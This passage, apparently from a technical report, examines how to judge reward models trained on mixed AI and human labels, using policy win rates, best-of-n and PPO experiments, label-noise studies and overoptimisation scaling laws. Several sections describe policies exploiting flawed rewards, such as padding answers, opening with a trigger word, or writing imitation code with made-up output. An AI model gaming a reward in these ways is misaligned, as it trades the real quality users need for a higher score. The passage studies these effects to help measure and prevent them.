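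Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, compared PPO with best-of-n in a simulation where a large reward model stood in for human preferences. Under PPO without a penalty, divergence from the initial policy grew roughly with the square of the number of steps, and PPO diverged far more than best-of-n for the same improvement. They concluded that divergence shouldn't be used to compare different methods. Developers can still use it within one method, for example to check that two PPO policies have moved equally far from the initial policy.

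Using the same PPO settings for both reward models doesn't guarantee that the two policies diverge equally from the starting policy. The best policy under the penalised objective is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$, so dividing every score by three has the same effect as tripling the penalty coefficient $\beta$. Random label errors at a rate of 30% shrink a reward model's margins to about a third. If the AI labels are that noisy and the human labels are clean, the mixed-label model's scores have only about a third as much influence on its policy at the same $\beta$. The developer should rescale the scores so that both reward models have the same spread on the starting policy's responses, or adjust $\beta$ until the two divergences match. Best-of-n doesn't need this adjustment because it uses only the order of the scores.

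### Who decides which policy is better

The best judges are people like those who will use the system, and they should not know which policy wrote which answer. Human judges are expensive, so developers often use a language model instead. This can make the test circular for a mixed-label model, as it can with AI-judged test pairs. If the same language model labelled the training data, the mixed-label policy scores higher for having learned that model's preferences.

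Suppose that on a fifth of the prompts the mixed-label policy writes longer answers that people find no better, and that the AI labeller picks the longer answer 80% of the time. If the policies are otherwise equal, people would give the mixed-label policy a 50% win rate, but the labeller would give it 56%. Using a different language model as the judge helps only if it doesn't share the preference for length. A judge from the same model family as one of the policies may also favour that policy, since Malik and colleagues found that reward models favour text from their own base model.

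An AI judge that often agrees with people on other responses may still be unreliable for comparing the mixed-label and full-human policies. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) judged policies with Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and reported that it agreed with human ratings on 97.5% of 2,830 pairs. In each pair, one response was written to meet a particular user's requirements and the other to miss them, and people rated them about 4.9 and 1.5 out of 5 for meeting the requirements. Answers from the two policies will be far closer than that, so the developer should check how well the judge agrees with people on those answers.

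Some studies don't use a judge. *PRMB* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) selected the best of 16 replies in simulated counselling sessions and scored the chosen reply by its textual similarity to a real or reference counsellor's reply. *PRMB* acknowledges that this similarity doesn't fully capture whether a reply is therapeutically appropriate. The measure would also penalise a policy that found a better reply than the counsellor's.

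### Nine reward models on Chatbot Arena

Frick and colleagues ran the most thorough test with human judges to validate their benchmark, PPE. They chose nine popular, high-scoring reward models from RewardBench and used each one to train a copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

The training set had 8,000 prompts: 7,000 from Chatbot Arena, 500 from a general-knowledge test and 500 from a mathematics test. The starting model wrote 16 responses to each prompt, at varying temperatures. For each prompt, each reward model's top-scoring response became the "chosen" one. The "rejected" one came from a randomly drawn rank, which was the same for all nine reward models. DPO then trained one policy on each reward model's pairs.

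For six days in September 2024, visitors to Chatbot Arena compared answers from the nine policies and three unmodified Llama models without knowing which model wrote which answer. Frick and colleagues used the 12,190 votes to calculate a Bradley-Terry score for each policy. The table also gives each reward model's accuracy on PPE's human votes.

| Reward model | Accuracy on human votes | Policy's score | 95% interval |
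|---|---|---|---|
| *Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, unmodified* | | 1228 | 1218–1238 |
| Athene-RM-70B | 66.6% | 1216 | 1206–1226 |
| Athene-RM-8B | 64.6% | 1209 | 1199–1219 |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 62.1% | 1204 | 1194–1212 |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 59.1% | 1200 | 1191–1209 |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 60.6% | 1189 | 1181–1198 |
| *Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the starting policy* | | 1178 | 1168–1187 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 62.4% | 1176 | 1166–1185 |
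| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 56.6% | 1173 | 1163–1182 |
| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 61.0% | 1173 | 1163–1182 |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 59.3% | 1172 | 1163–1180 |
| *Llama-3-8B-Instruct, unmodified* | | 1152 | 1143–1162 |

The best reward model raised the 8-billion-parameter policy's score most of the way to that of the 70-billion-parameter policy. The resulting policy's 38-point lead over the starting policy corresponds to a win rate of about 55% on Chatbot Arena's scale. Four of the nine reward models, including the largest, Nemotron, produced no detectable improvement. The gap between the best and worst of the nine policies corresponds to a win rate of only 56%. With about 190 votes per pair, comparing two policies directly would have had a margin of error of seven percentage points. The intervals in the table are narrower because each score pools about 2,000 votes against all the other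 policies.

Accuracy on human votes predicted the policies' scores better than any other measure the researchers tried, with a reported correlation of 0.77 across nine models. The standard interval for a correlation uses its inverse hyperbolic tangent, which has a standard error of about $1/\sqrt{k-3}$ for $k$ models. Here the transformed value is 1.02, with a standard error of 0.41. Converting back gives a 95% interval from 0.22 to 0.95, so the true correlation could be anything from weak to nearly perfect.

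Much of the correlation also depends on the two Athene reward models, which several of the PPE researchers had helped to build. The published scores for overall accuracy give a correlation of 0.71 with these models and 0.28 without them. Chatbot Arena also supplied the votes used to measure accuracy, most of the training prompts and the final judges. The correlation is likely to be weaker for a developer whose annotators differ from the system's users.

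A reward model's accuracy can be only loosely related to the quality of the policy it produces. InternLM2-7B and Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B matched almost the same share of votes, yet their policies ended 28 points apart, which corresponds to a win rate of about 54% for the stronger policy. OffsetBias produced the fourth-best policy, although it was slightly less accurate (59.1%) than a baseline that judged responses only by their length (59.8%).

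Frick and colleagues also tested whether a reward model's best, typical or worst category of prompt best predicted its policy's score. They used six categories, including hard, mathematical and coding prompts, and put the reward model's scores on a common scale. The correlation was highest, at 0.80, towards the worst category. They explain this by saying that a policy can exploit a weakness in any one area. That is plausible, and it would matter for a mixed-label model whose AI labeller is poor at one kind of prompt, but a rise from 0.77 to 0.80 is far too small to establish it with nine models.

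Across the nine reward models, RewardBench scores were negatively correlated with the scores of the policies that the models trained. The models had been picked partly for doing well on RewardBench, so their scores on it varied little. The result therefore applies to choosing among top models, not to whether a reward model with a very low RewardBench score would train a good policy.

Ranking whole language models correctly didn't ensure a better policy either. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B ordered the 20 models in PPE's vote data almost exactly as people did, with a rank correlation of 0.95, but it had the lowest accuracy of the nine reward models on individual pairs and didn't improve the policy trained with it. A developer therefore learns very little about how a mixed-label reward model will perform in training by checking that it ranks well-known chatbots in the right order.

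### RewardBench 2's best-of-16 and PPO experiments

Malik and colleagues used many more reward models but evaluated policies mostly on standard tests of mathematics, coding, knowledge and instruction following.

In the best-of-n experiment, the language model Tulu 3 8B SFT wrote 16 answers to each prompt from seven such tests, and each of 113 reward models picked one answer per prompt. The reward models' scores on RewardBench 2 had a correlation of 0.87 with the average scores of the answers they picked. The 95% interval, calculated as before, is 0.82 to 0.91, but many of the reward models were variants of a few training recipes and so were not independent.

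Two features of the design favour a high correlation. First, the reward models ranged from excellent to very poor, which raises the correlation here as it did between benchmarks. Among the 14 competent reward models whose scores the paper lists individually, the correlation is about 0.65. Second, Malik and colleagues chose a fairly weak language model to write the answers. With stronger models, most of the 16 answers were already right, so the reward model's choice mattered less. A developer with a strong policy should expect best-of-n on tests like these to show smaller differences between reward models.

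The PPO experiment trained Tulu 3 8B SFT separately against each of 17 reward models and averaged each policy's results on nine tests. The starting policy scored 54.1. A version trained with DPO on the same preference data as many of the reward models scored 60.3.

| Reward models | Number | RewardBench 2 score | Score after PPO | Best-of-16 score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Built on Tulu, trained on the Tulu data | 9 | 49.8–68.5 | 59.5–60.7 | 48.0–53.8 |
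| Same, with labels deliberately flipped | 3 | 6.1–41.4 | 38.0–56.4 | 20.8–49.8 |
| Built on Tulu, trained only on Skywork's data | 2 | 65.8–67.1 | 57.0–58.5 | 49.2–50.0 |
| Built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 3 | 69.5–72.6 | 54.5–56.4 | 54.7–56.4 |

The PPO and best-of-16 columns cover different sets of tests, so scores are comparable only within a column. Some of the nine reward models in the first row were trained on Skywork's data as well as Tulu's.

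Those nine reward models differed by almost 19 points on RewardBench 2, but the scores of the policies trained with them differed by only 1.2. The best policy came from the reward model with the second-lowest benchmark score. Malik and colleagues note that an earlier PPO study had found the same thing. Clearly bad reward models did produce worse policies. Flipping labels in one recipe lowered the policy's score from 60.7 to 56.4, and in another it produced a policy far worse than the one PPO had started from.

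The Llama-based reward models scored highest on the benchmark and in best-of-16 but barely improved the policy under PPO. Tulu and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct share a base model, but the difference in their fine-tuning was enough to cause this. Lowering the KL penalty from 0.05 to 0.0325 did not close the gap. The reward models trained only on Skywork's data did somewhat better but also fell short of the nine. Malik and colleagues attribute this shortfall to a mismatch between the prompts used to train the reward models and those used in PPO.

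The lineage effect could easily confound a comparison between human and AI labels. If the full-human reward model starts from the policy's own checkpoint and the mixed-label one starts from a different checkpoint, the resulting policies may differ by four or five points for reasons unrelated to the labels. The prompts can have a similar effect. If the 2,000 human-labelled pairs come from an old product and the 48,000 AI-labelled pairs come from current traffic, the mixed-label policy may beat the small-human one only because its reward model was trained on better prompts.

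### What a tie between policies can mean

If the mixed-label and full-human policies perform equally well, the reward models may be equally good, or the optimisation may have been too weak to reveal a difference between them. A rough calculation shows that weak optimisation can easily hide such a difference.

Suppose the quality of the starting policy's answers to a prompt follows a bell curve, and a reward model's score is the true quality plus independent noise. If the correlation between score and quality is ρ, the reward model's true accuracy on pairs of these answers is $\tfrac{1}{2} + \arcsin(\rho)/\pi$. In the running example, the true accuracies of 90% for the mixed-label model and 92% for the full-human model correspond to correlations of 0.95 and 0.97. With a perfect reward model, the highest-scoring of 16 answers would be 1.77 standard deviations above average quality. It would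 be 1.68 above with the mixed-label model and 1.71 above with the full-human model.

If each policy draws its own 16 answers, the full-human policy's answer is truly better about 51.5% of the time. Judges who err on 25% of comparisons would prefer it only 50.7% of the time. Detecting that difference would take about 30,000 judgements, while about 2,500 human labels would establish a match in accuracy at a two-point margin. Comparing policies can detect larger differences with fewer judgements. If the small-human model has a true accuracy of 82%, judges would prefer the full-human policy's answer to the small-human policy's in about 55% of comparisons, and about 700 judgements would be enough to detect this.

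A non-inferiority margin on the win rate should therefore differ in size from a margin on accuracy. A developer who accepts any win rate above 48% needs about 3,900 judgements if the policies are equal. But under these assumptions, a mixed-label model with a true accuracy of 87%, five points below the full-human model's, would pass with that margin.

These figures are for best-of-16 and don't directly measure PPO, where the effect of small flaws in a reward model can grow as the policy learns to exploit them. They may still help explain why Malik and colleagues' nine policies looked the same. Runs with identical listed settings also scored differently, with one pair at 59.5 and 60.3 and another at 54.5 and 55.8. Ordinary variation between runs is about as large as the 1.2-point spread among the nine policies, so the experiment can't rank them.

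A tie between the mixed-label and full-human policies is more informative if the developer also tests a policy that should lose, such as one from the small-human model or from a model trained on deliberately corrupted labels. If that policy also ties with the full-human policy, the test could not have detected a poor mixed-label model either. If it clearly loses, the tie between the other two rules out a difference of that size.

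### Controls

Chatbot Arena voters tend to prefer longer answers, so a policy may win by writing more. Athene-RM-70B's accuracy on PPE's votes fell from 66.6% to 55.8% on pairs where people had preferred the shorter answer. Developers can adjust each policy's score for style by adding terms for length and formatting to the Bradley-Terry model. When Frick and colleagues did this, all nine policies lost between two and seven points, and the best one's lead over the starting policy shrank from 38 to 32, so style explained only a small part of the improvement. If users want longer answers, the adjustment removes a real gain, so the developer should report the win rate with and without it.

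**Choice of checkpoint.** Malik and colleagues reported each policy's best intermediate checkpoint. This makes a reward model whose policy peaks and then deteriorates look as good as one whose policy stays at its peak. PPE's best-of-K results on questions with checkable answers show how large such a drop can be. When reward models chose among answers by Claude 3 Haiku, InternLM2-7B-Reward's share of correct picks peaked at 57% on average and fell to 46% when it chose among 32 answers. Athene-RM-70B's share peaked at 63% and fell only to 61%. The developer should fix a stopping rule beforehand, choose checkpoints using separate prompts, and report the final checkpoint as well.

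Policy training adds to the variation between reward models trained with different seeds, so the developer needs several reward models of each kind and at least one policy trained with each reward model.

A weak reward model may produce good answers under light optimisation but fail under stronger optimisation, such as best-of-n with n = 64 instead of n = 4, or twice as many PPO steps. For best-of-n, the developer can test several strengths with little extra computation, because one pool of 64 answers per prompt also provides the results for every smaller n. If both reward models choose from the same pool, they will often pick the same answer, and people only have to judge the prompts on which they differ. For PPO, each strength requires checkpoints from both policies at matching divergences from the starting model, and a new set of human judgments.

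These controls multiply the amount of training needed. Four reward models with three seeds each and three PPO strengths give 36 policies to compare. The developer could reduce the training by taking all three strengths from one run for each reward model and seed, but that still leaves 12 PPO runs.

### How much weight the comparison deserves

The policy experiments support Frick and colleagues' view that, in principle, only the final policy matters. Benchmark scores would have favoured several reward models that failed to improve the policy, and testing on fixed pairs could not have revealed the lineage effect. On this view, saturation strengthens the case for mixed labels. If PPO produces the same policy from a reward model with a mediocre benchmark score as from one that scores 19 points higher, a small loss of accuracy from using AI labels may not make the policy worse.

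That argument holds for the training run that the developer tested, but it is weaker if the reward model will have other uses. Malik and colleagues list data filtering and inference-time selection among those uses, and their Llama-based models were the best at selection but among the worst in PPO. A result from one policy, training method and amount of optimization also may not carry over to a stronger policy trained for longer.

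Cost is also a serious obstacle. Frick, Li and colleagues write in *Preference Proxy Evaluations* that training a language model with a reward model or AI judge can cost hundreds of thousands or millions of dollars. Because of the cost, they tested only nine reward models, training one policy with each from the same starting policy and with the same training method, and they caution that results with PPO might differ.

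Benchmark studies that try to validate themselves this way with only a few reward models produce very little evidence. Ma and colleagues ranked six reward models by the policies the models produced and found rank correlations with their benchmark of 0.26 for best-of-16 and 0.37 for PPO. With six models, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.89 to be significant at the 5% level. Their confidence intervals account for variation across the thousands of test pairs but not for the small number of models. Zhou and colleagues' counselling benchmark had a rank correlation of 0.70 with best-of-16 results, compared with 0.63 for RewardBench 2. Their p-values imply nine reward models, too few to distinguish the two correlations.

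Comparing policies is best for catching large failures that accuracy misses, such as a mismatch between reward model and policy or a bias that the policy learns to exploit. Accuracy on pairs where the two reward models disagree is a much more sensitive test of small differences. If the budget allows only one full PPO comparison, it should use the policy and optimisation strength planned for release, and include the small-human model's policy as a baseline that is expected to lose.

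## Why equally accurate reward models can train different policies

In Frick and colleagues' test on Chatbot Arena, two reward models that agreed with almost the same share of human votes trained policies of clearly different quality. Held-out accuracy measures how often a reward model errs, but the policy's quality also depends on the kind of errors, because optimisation moves the policy towards responses the reward model overrates. A mixed-label model could therefore match the accuracy of one trained only on human labels and still train a worse policy, if the AI labels made its errors more harmful.

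### When a reward model's errors are pure noise

The best-of-16 calculation for the running example treated a reward model's score as true quality plus random noise:

$$r = r^* + z.$$

Here $r^*$ is the true quality of a response and $z$ is noise that has nothing to do with quality. Suppose both follow bell curves centred on zero, with standard deviations $\sigma_r$ and $\sigma_z$ across the responses that the starting policy might write to a prompt. The correlation between score and quality is then

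$$\rho = \frac{\sigma_r}{\sqrt{\sigma_r^2 + \sigma_z^2}}.$$

The accuracy formula in that calculation depends only on ρ. To derive it, take two responses, and let $D^*$ be the difference in their quality and $D$ the difference in their scores. The reward model ranks the pair correctly when $D$ and $D^*$ have the same sign. The correlation between $D$ and $D^*$ is also ρ, because taking differences doubles both variances and the covariance. After rescaling each to a standard deviation of one, we can write

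$$D^* = U, \qquad D = \rho U + \sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,V,$$

where $U$ and $V$ are independent and normal. Now treat $(U, V)$ as a point on a plane. It is equally likely to lie in any direction from the origin. $D^*$ changes sign across one line through the origin and $D$ across another, and the angle between these lines is $\arccos\rho$. The signs differ only in the two opposite wedges between the lines, which together cover $2\arccos\rho$ of the full $2\pi$. Therefore

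$$\text{accuracy} = 1 - \frac{\arccos\rho}{\pi} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin\rho}{\pi}.$$

*Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2024) used the same noise model but left the accuracy as an integral and solved it numerically.

The noise model also gives the real share of a high score. Among responses with score $r$, the average true quality is

$$E[r^* \mid r] = \frac{\sigma_r^2}{\sigma_r^2 + \sigma_z^2}\, r = \rho^2 r.$$

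If a developer selects responses that score one point higher on average, their true quality is only ρ² points higher, and the rest of the increase in score is favourable noise.

| True accuracy | ρ | Share of gained score that is real (ρ²) |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.31 | 10% |
| 70% | 0.59 | 35% |
| 75% | 0.71 | 50% |
| 82% | 0.84 | 71% |
| 90% | 0.95 | 90% |
| 92% | 0.97 | 94% |

At 75% accuracy, half of the gain measured by the reward model is real, a fraction equal to ρ². The policy still achieves 71% of the improvement it would have achieved with a perfect reward model, because that fraction is ρ.

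In the running example, the mixed-label and full-human models have true accuracies of 90% and 92%, so about nine tenths of the score gained is real for both. In practice, equally accurate reward models can train policies of different quality, and true quality can fall as the score rises. If all reward models behaved as in the example, equally accurate models would train equally good policies, and true quality would never fall as the score rose, because ρ² is always positive.

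### When the errors all point the same way

Two hypothetical reward models each rank 90% of pairs of the starting policy's answers correctly. The random-error model follows the noise model above. About 5% of the starting policy's answers are padded, meaning that they are much longer than the others and worse than all of them. The padding-prone model always scores a padded answer above a normal one, but ranks every other pair correctly. About one pair in ten contains exactly one padded answer, so this model's accuracy is also 90%.

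Best-of-n soon separates the two. The table gives the average true quality of the chosen answers, in standard deviations above the starting policy's average.

| n | Quality with random-error model | Quality with padding-prone model | Padded answers chosen by padding-prone model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 5% |
| 4 | +1.0 | +0.5 | 20% |
| 16 | +1.7 | −0.4 | 58% |
| 64 | +2.2 | −1.7 | 97% |

With four answers to choose from, the padding-prone model still gives half the improvement. With 16, its policy is worse than the starting one, and with 64, almost every chosen answer is padded. PPO could reach that point faster because it can make padded answers more common, while best-of-n can only choose from answers the starting policy writes. Real flaws are less extreme, but a milder one would produce the same pattern at a larger n.

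An AI labeller is more likely than a group of people to introduce a consistent error such as favouring padding. Different annotators make different mistakes, but a single language model that labels 48,000 pairs applies the same preferences to all of them. In 2023, Saito, Wataoka and colleagues found in *Verbosity Bias in Preference Labeling by Large Language Models* that GPT-4 preferred longer answers more than people did. The direction of the length bias now depends on the labeller. In the tests reported in *Judging the Judges*, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o marked down answers that contained filler but still rewarded longer answers that were more complete.

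*One Bias After Another* (2026) found a length-related bias in every reward model it tested, and several of the newer ones penalised long answers. Their developers had curated the training data to remove a preference for length, and sometimes overcorrected so far that the model preferred a short wrong answer to a correct one. Correcting AI labels for length can therefore create the opposite bias, and a policy trained on the resulting reward model would learn to be terse.

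### Experiments with faulty answer checkers

The cleanest experiments on random and systematic errors come from a related kind of training that uses a program, rather than a reward model, to check whether each answer is correct. Because the right answers are known, researchers can add errors of a chosen kind to the checker and see how they affect training.

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, 2026) trained two small language models, Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B, to add and subtract decimal numbers. When the checker grading the answers made a moderate number of random errors, training was slower but reached about the same final performance. When it accepted any answer containing the word "Certainly", the model learned to open with that word and its arithmetic stopped improving early. When it accepted any answer containing the word "python", performance fell almost to zero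 because the model learned to write imitation code and make up the output.

These two words had different effects because of what usually accompanied them. Egashira and colleagues tested many three-token triggers and found that the outcome depended largely on how often the starting model already produced the trigger and whether answers with it were better or worse than average. Common triggers caused collapse when they went with bad answers and a plateau when they went with good ones. Rare triggers that went with bad answers disappeared. Length is a common trigger in any policy's answers, so a bias towards it is risky, and the damage depends on whether the policy's longer answers are better.

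Another experiment by Egashira and colleagues shows that error rate can be a poor guide to training results. One checker accepted wrong answers that were close to the right one, whether too high or too low, and training stalled. The researchers then halved the range of accepted errors and put it all on one side of the right answer. This checker made fewer mistakes at the start of training but produced worse results, particularly for OLMo3-7B.

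Wrongly rejecting good answers did less harm than wrongly accepting bad ones. Even when the checker rejected every answer in English, Qwen3 kept learning arithmetic because it switched to Chinese. Preference labels don't separate these errors, since a label that wrongly rejects one response also wrongly accepts the other.

*Rate or Fate?* (2026) explains why random errors are fairly harmless here. It defines $J$ as the rate at which the checker accepts right answers minus the rate at which it accepts wrong ones. As long as $J$ is positive, training heads for the same end point, but at $J = 0.5$ it takes about twice as many steps as with a perfect checker. If the checker flips a fraction ε of all verdicts at random, $J$ equals 1 − 2ε, which is also the factor by which label noise shrinks a gap in measured accuracy.

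*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of checker errors and concludes that the structure of the errors matters more than their rate. It adds that random errors do lower the final result when the number of training steps is fixed or there is a KL penalty. PPO with a reward model usually has both.

These experiments used pass-or-fail rewards, and Egashira and colleagues' task was arithmetic, so their numbers don't carry over to a reward model. But they do suggest a use for the scarce human labels, which is to have people judge some of the policy's answers during training. Egashira and colleagues replaced the faulty checker with an accurate one on some training steps. Doing so once every ten steps largely rescued runs that had stalled, but runs that had collapsed needed it every other step. Two thousand human judgements would cover only a small part of a long PPO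 run, and the developer would need to leave some of them out of the reward model's training set.

### Overoptimisation

Overoptimisation means pushing a policy so far towards a reward model's scores that true quality stalls or falls while the scores keep rising. Gao and colleagues first measured it in 2022. In their simulation, a gold reward model with 6 billion parameters stood in for people and labelled 100,000 comparisons. They trained reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on those labels, optimised policies against them, and scored the results with the gold model.

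The gold score rose and then fell. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, two simple curves fitted the results:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{PPO}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d).$$

The coefficient α sets how fast quality rises at first, and β sets how soon it starts to fall. Under best-of-n, quality peaks at $d = \alpha/(2\beta)$. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n curve using data up to n = 1,000, then found that it held up to n = 60,000.

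They traced α to the kind of noise in the first table of this section and β to failures on unfamiliar responses, such as unusually long ones. If longer answers are always better in the training data, the reward model learns to prefer longer answers at any length, and the policy eventually writes answers far longer than any in that data. They had seen this in other experiments with InstructGPT's data. Larger reward models had a smaller β, so policies trained on them could move further before quality fell.

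Gao and colleagues also found weak evidence that two reward models with the same loss on held-out labels were equally robust, regardless of their size or the amount of training data. This would support relying on held-out tests, but the gold model in their experiment supplied both the training labels and the held-out labels, so the labels could not be biased. In the running example, the AI labeller supplies most of the training labels and people are the standard. The mixed-label model can fail because it departs from its labeller, which Gao and colleagues measured, and also because the labeller departs from people. They say the main thing their experiment leaves out is the gap between the labels and what people actually want.

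Gao and colleagues reported that reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. The small-human model in the running example was trained on 2,000. If it is close to useless, beating it shows little about the AI labels. Current base models probably need fewer labels than those of 2022. Gao and colleagues also found that larger models needed as many comparisons as smaller ones, but they noted that other internal results contradicted this.

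One common remedy is to collect fresh labels on the policy's new answers and retrain the reward model. Under simplifying assumptions, Gao and colleagues calculated that splitting the same distance into $k$ such rounds adds $\beta d \log k$ to the final quality. This recovers some of the quality lost to unfamiliar responses but none of the quality lost to noise. Cheap AI labels make more rounds affordable, but if the labeller favours padding, each round trains the reward model to favour it again, on answers that contain more of it.

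How much data a reward model needs before a developer can push hard against it was unclear until recently. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived and tested a rule in which the best attainable improvement grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\, K\}},$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the permitted KL divergence. In their experiments, a 70-billion-parameter gold model labelled up to 300,000 pairs, and the rule explained 97% to 99% of the variation in results.

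Going from 2,000 to 50,000 labels raises $\log M$ from 7.6 to 10.8, which increases the attainable improvement by about a fifth. The increase is larger if few comparisons are relevant to any one prompt, in theory about 44% if only one in a hundred is. Either way, the extra labels help only if the developer also lets the policy drift further. The rule still held when Aouad and colleagues added random errors to the labels, so it may well describe AI labels whose errors behave like noise. It assumes that labels favour the better response on average. If the labeller prefers padding, more labels would let the developer optimise harder towards padded answers.

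Overoptimisation also occurs in methods that don't train a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the curve Gao and colleagues used for PPO also fits DPO and similar methods, with GPT-4's judgements as a proxy for true quality. Smaller models relied more on length, and adding a length correction to training did not stop the overoptimisation.

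### How well accuracy predicts the policy

To test directly whether accuracy predicts policy quality, Wen and colleagues trained ten reward models from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, each with a different share of its training labels flipped at random. Each model served in turn as the gold model, with the other nine as imperfect reward models, which gave 90 pairings. For each pairing, they measured how often the two models agreed on response pairs from RewardBench. They also measured how much the policy improved when optimised against the imperfect model, as a fraction of the improvement from optimising against the gold model. Under the noise model, that fraction would be ρ for best-of-n, and accuracy would predict it perfectly.

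The rank correlation between accuracy and this fraction was 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.61 for PPO. The 90 pairings reuse the same ten models, so they provide much less evidence than 90 independent tests would. Picking the most accurate reward model worked moderately well. Under PPO, the resulting policy did about as well in the rankings as one that always came second.

Reward models with similar accuracy behaved differently as optimisation got stronger. True quality hardly fell, however strong the optimisation, when the gold model was the one trained on unflipped labels, but it fell under nearly every other reward model when the gold model was one trained with 15% of its labels flipped. So random errors in the labels do not necessarily produce random errors in the scores, because a neural network fits the label errors in its own way.

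Wen and colleagues also looked for better predictors. Calibration error, the gap between a reward model's stated probabilities and how often it is right, was a very weak predictor, with rank correlations of 0.17 for best-of-n and 0.06 for PPO. This makes sense because stretching or shrinking all the scores changes the calibration but not which response scores highest. So a mixed-label model that is underconfident because of random AI-label errors is not necessarily worse.

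Scoring five responses per prompt instead of two raised the correlation from 0.64 to 0.66 for best-of-n and from 0.64 to 0.67 for PPO. These gains are small compared with the variation between test sets. When Wen and colleagues held the number of noisy pairwise comparisons constant, more responses per prompt still helped for best-of-n but not clearly for PPO. A developer who pays people by the comparison shouldn't expect much benefit from scoring more responses per prompt.

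The choice of test pairs made more difference. For best-of-n, the most informative pairs contained a middling response and a poor one, while for PPO they contained a very good response and a middling one. PPO moves the policy towards better responses, so errors among good responses matter more. Many test sets consist mainly of easy pairs, which would be the least useful for comparing a mixed-label model with one trained only on human labels before a PPO run.

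These results come from random flips, the mildest kind of error, so the correlations may well be lower for models that differ in the direction of their errors. There is a hint of this in one side experiment, where accuracy predicted best-of-n results less well for reward models that differed in how much of the training data they had seen than for reward models that differed in size.

### Swapping human labels on purpose

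Wu trained reward models on the 160,800 pairs of HH-RLHF after swapping the chosen and rejected responses in some of them. Wu used two small base models, DeBERTa (86 million parameters) and Gemma-2-2B (2 billion), and repeated every condition with three to five random seeds.

Swapping 10% of the labels lowered the smaller model's accuracy by only 0.9 points, and swapping 30% lowered it by 4.5. The model's choices changed more. With 10% swapped, it picked a different response from the model trained without swaps on 11% of test pairs, and with 30% swapped, on 20%. Some of that is ordinary variation between training runs, but comparing accuracy alone would not show how often the models disagree.

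The average score margin, the amount by which the preferred response outscored the other, fell faster. It halved when Wu had swapped 16% of the labels used to train DeBERTa and 33% of those used to train Gemma. The noise formula predicts that random swaps multiply the margin for close pairs by 1 − 2ε, so their margin should halve at 25%, which is between the two results. Wu suggests that larger models may tolerate more swapped labels, though two models are too few to establish a trend.

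Which labels Wu swapped mattered more than how many. Wu swapped the 30% of pairs with the smallest margins (close pairs) in one version and the 30% with the largest (clear pairs) in another. Swapping the close pairs nearly eliminated the margin for both base models and changed the smaller model's choice on 40% of test pairs, almost as many as swapping half of all labels at random. Swapping the clear pairs left the margin largely intact and changed 23% of choices. Wu attributes this to close pairs contributing a disproportionate share of what the model learns. That is a little surprising, since a wrong label on a clear pair contradicts the scores more and so causes a larger correction during training. The result needs repeating on other data.

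If it holds, an experiment that flips labels at random would understate the damage from an AI labeller with the same overall error rate. People are least consistent on close pairs, and an AI labeller is also likely to make more errors on them than on clear pairs. This would affect the experiment by Xia and colleagues that comes closest to the running example.

Wu also used the reward models for best-of-n selection on 200 prompts, with up to 64 answers per prompt from another language model. A reward model trained on unswapped labels served as the gold standard. The improvement by that standard shrank as Wu swapped more labels, and it disappeared at 50%, where the labels are pure noise. But every reward model's own scores kept rising with n, even those of the model trained on pure noise. So a rise in the mixed-label model's own score during optimisation is not evidence that the model works.

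Wu's gold model was trained on HH-RLHF's original labels, which have a noise rate of 25% to 33% based on the agreement figures given earlier. It inherited whatever biases the annotators shared, so the experiment measures departure from one noisy reward model, not from people's preferences. The finding about rising scores doesn't depend on the gold model, but exactly where the improvement disappears might depend on it for less extreme shares of swapped labels.

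As Wu randomly swapped more labels, the reward model became less confident and made no more high-confidence mistakes than before. With half of the labels swapped, it ranked responses partly by length, with a rank correlation of 0.39. If a labeller had a consistent bias, the reward model would probably learn it as readily as a real preference, so its margins would stay large on the pairs it gets wrong. A developer who finds large margins in the mixed-label model can therefore rule out a lot of random noise in the AI labels, but not a bias. Comparing its margins with those of the small-human model on padded and unpadded answers would be a better check for bias.

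### Scores that barely separate the policy's own answers

A reward model can rank every pair correctly and still train a policy slowly. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies the variance of the scores that a reward model gives to the policy's own answers to a prompt. This variance equals half the average squared difference between the scores of two such answers, so it measures how far apart the scores are, which accuracy does not.

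Razin and colleagues' main theorem gives a minimum time for the policy to improve by any fixed amount. This time depends on how much the reward model's scores vary across the policy's answers. It scales as the variance to the power −1/3, so cutting the variance to an eighth doubles the minimum time. Policy-gradient methods such as PPO reinforce answers that score above the policy's average, so if the likely answers all score nearly the same, there is almost nothing to reinforce. A second theorem shows that a perfectly accurate reward model can train a policy arbitrarily slowly while a very inaccurate one trains it quickly. They also proved that the better of two reward models can depend on the starting policy.

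Razin and colleagues tested this with an existing reward model, ArmoRM, as the gold standard. ArmoRM labelled both pairs of answers written by the starting policy (a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model) and pairs from UltraFeedback, a public dataset of answers by other models. The researchers trained five reward models on different mixtures of the two. They also built a perfectly accurate model by compressing ArmoRM's scores without changing their order, and put all the scores on a common scale before measuring the variance.

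| Reward model | Score variance | Accuracy on the policy's own answers | Accuracy on UltraFeedback answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| All prompts with the policy's own pairs | 0.63 | 66% | 63% |
| Half with the policy's own pairs | 0.56 | 64% | 76% |
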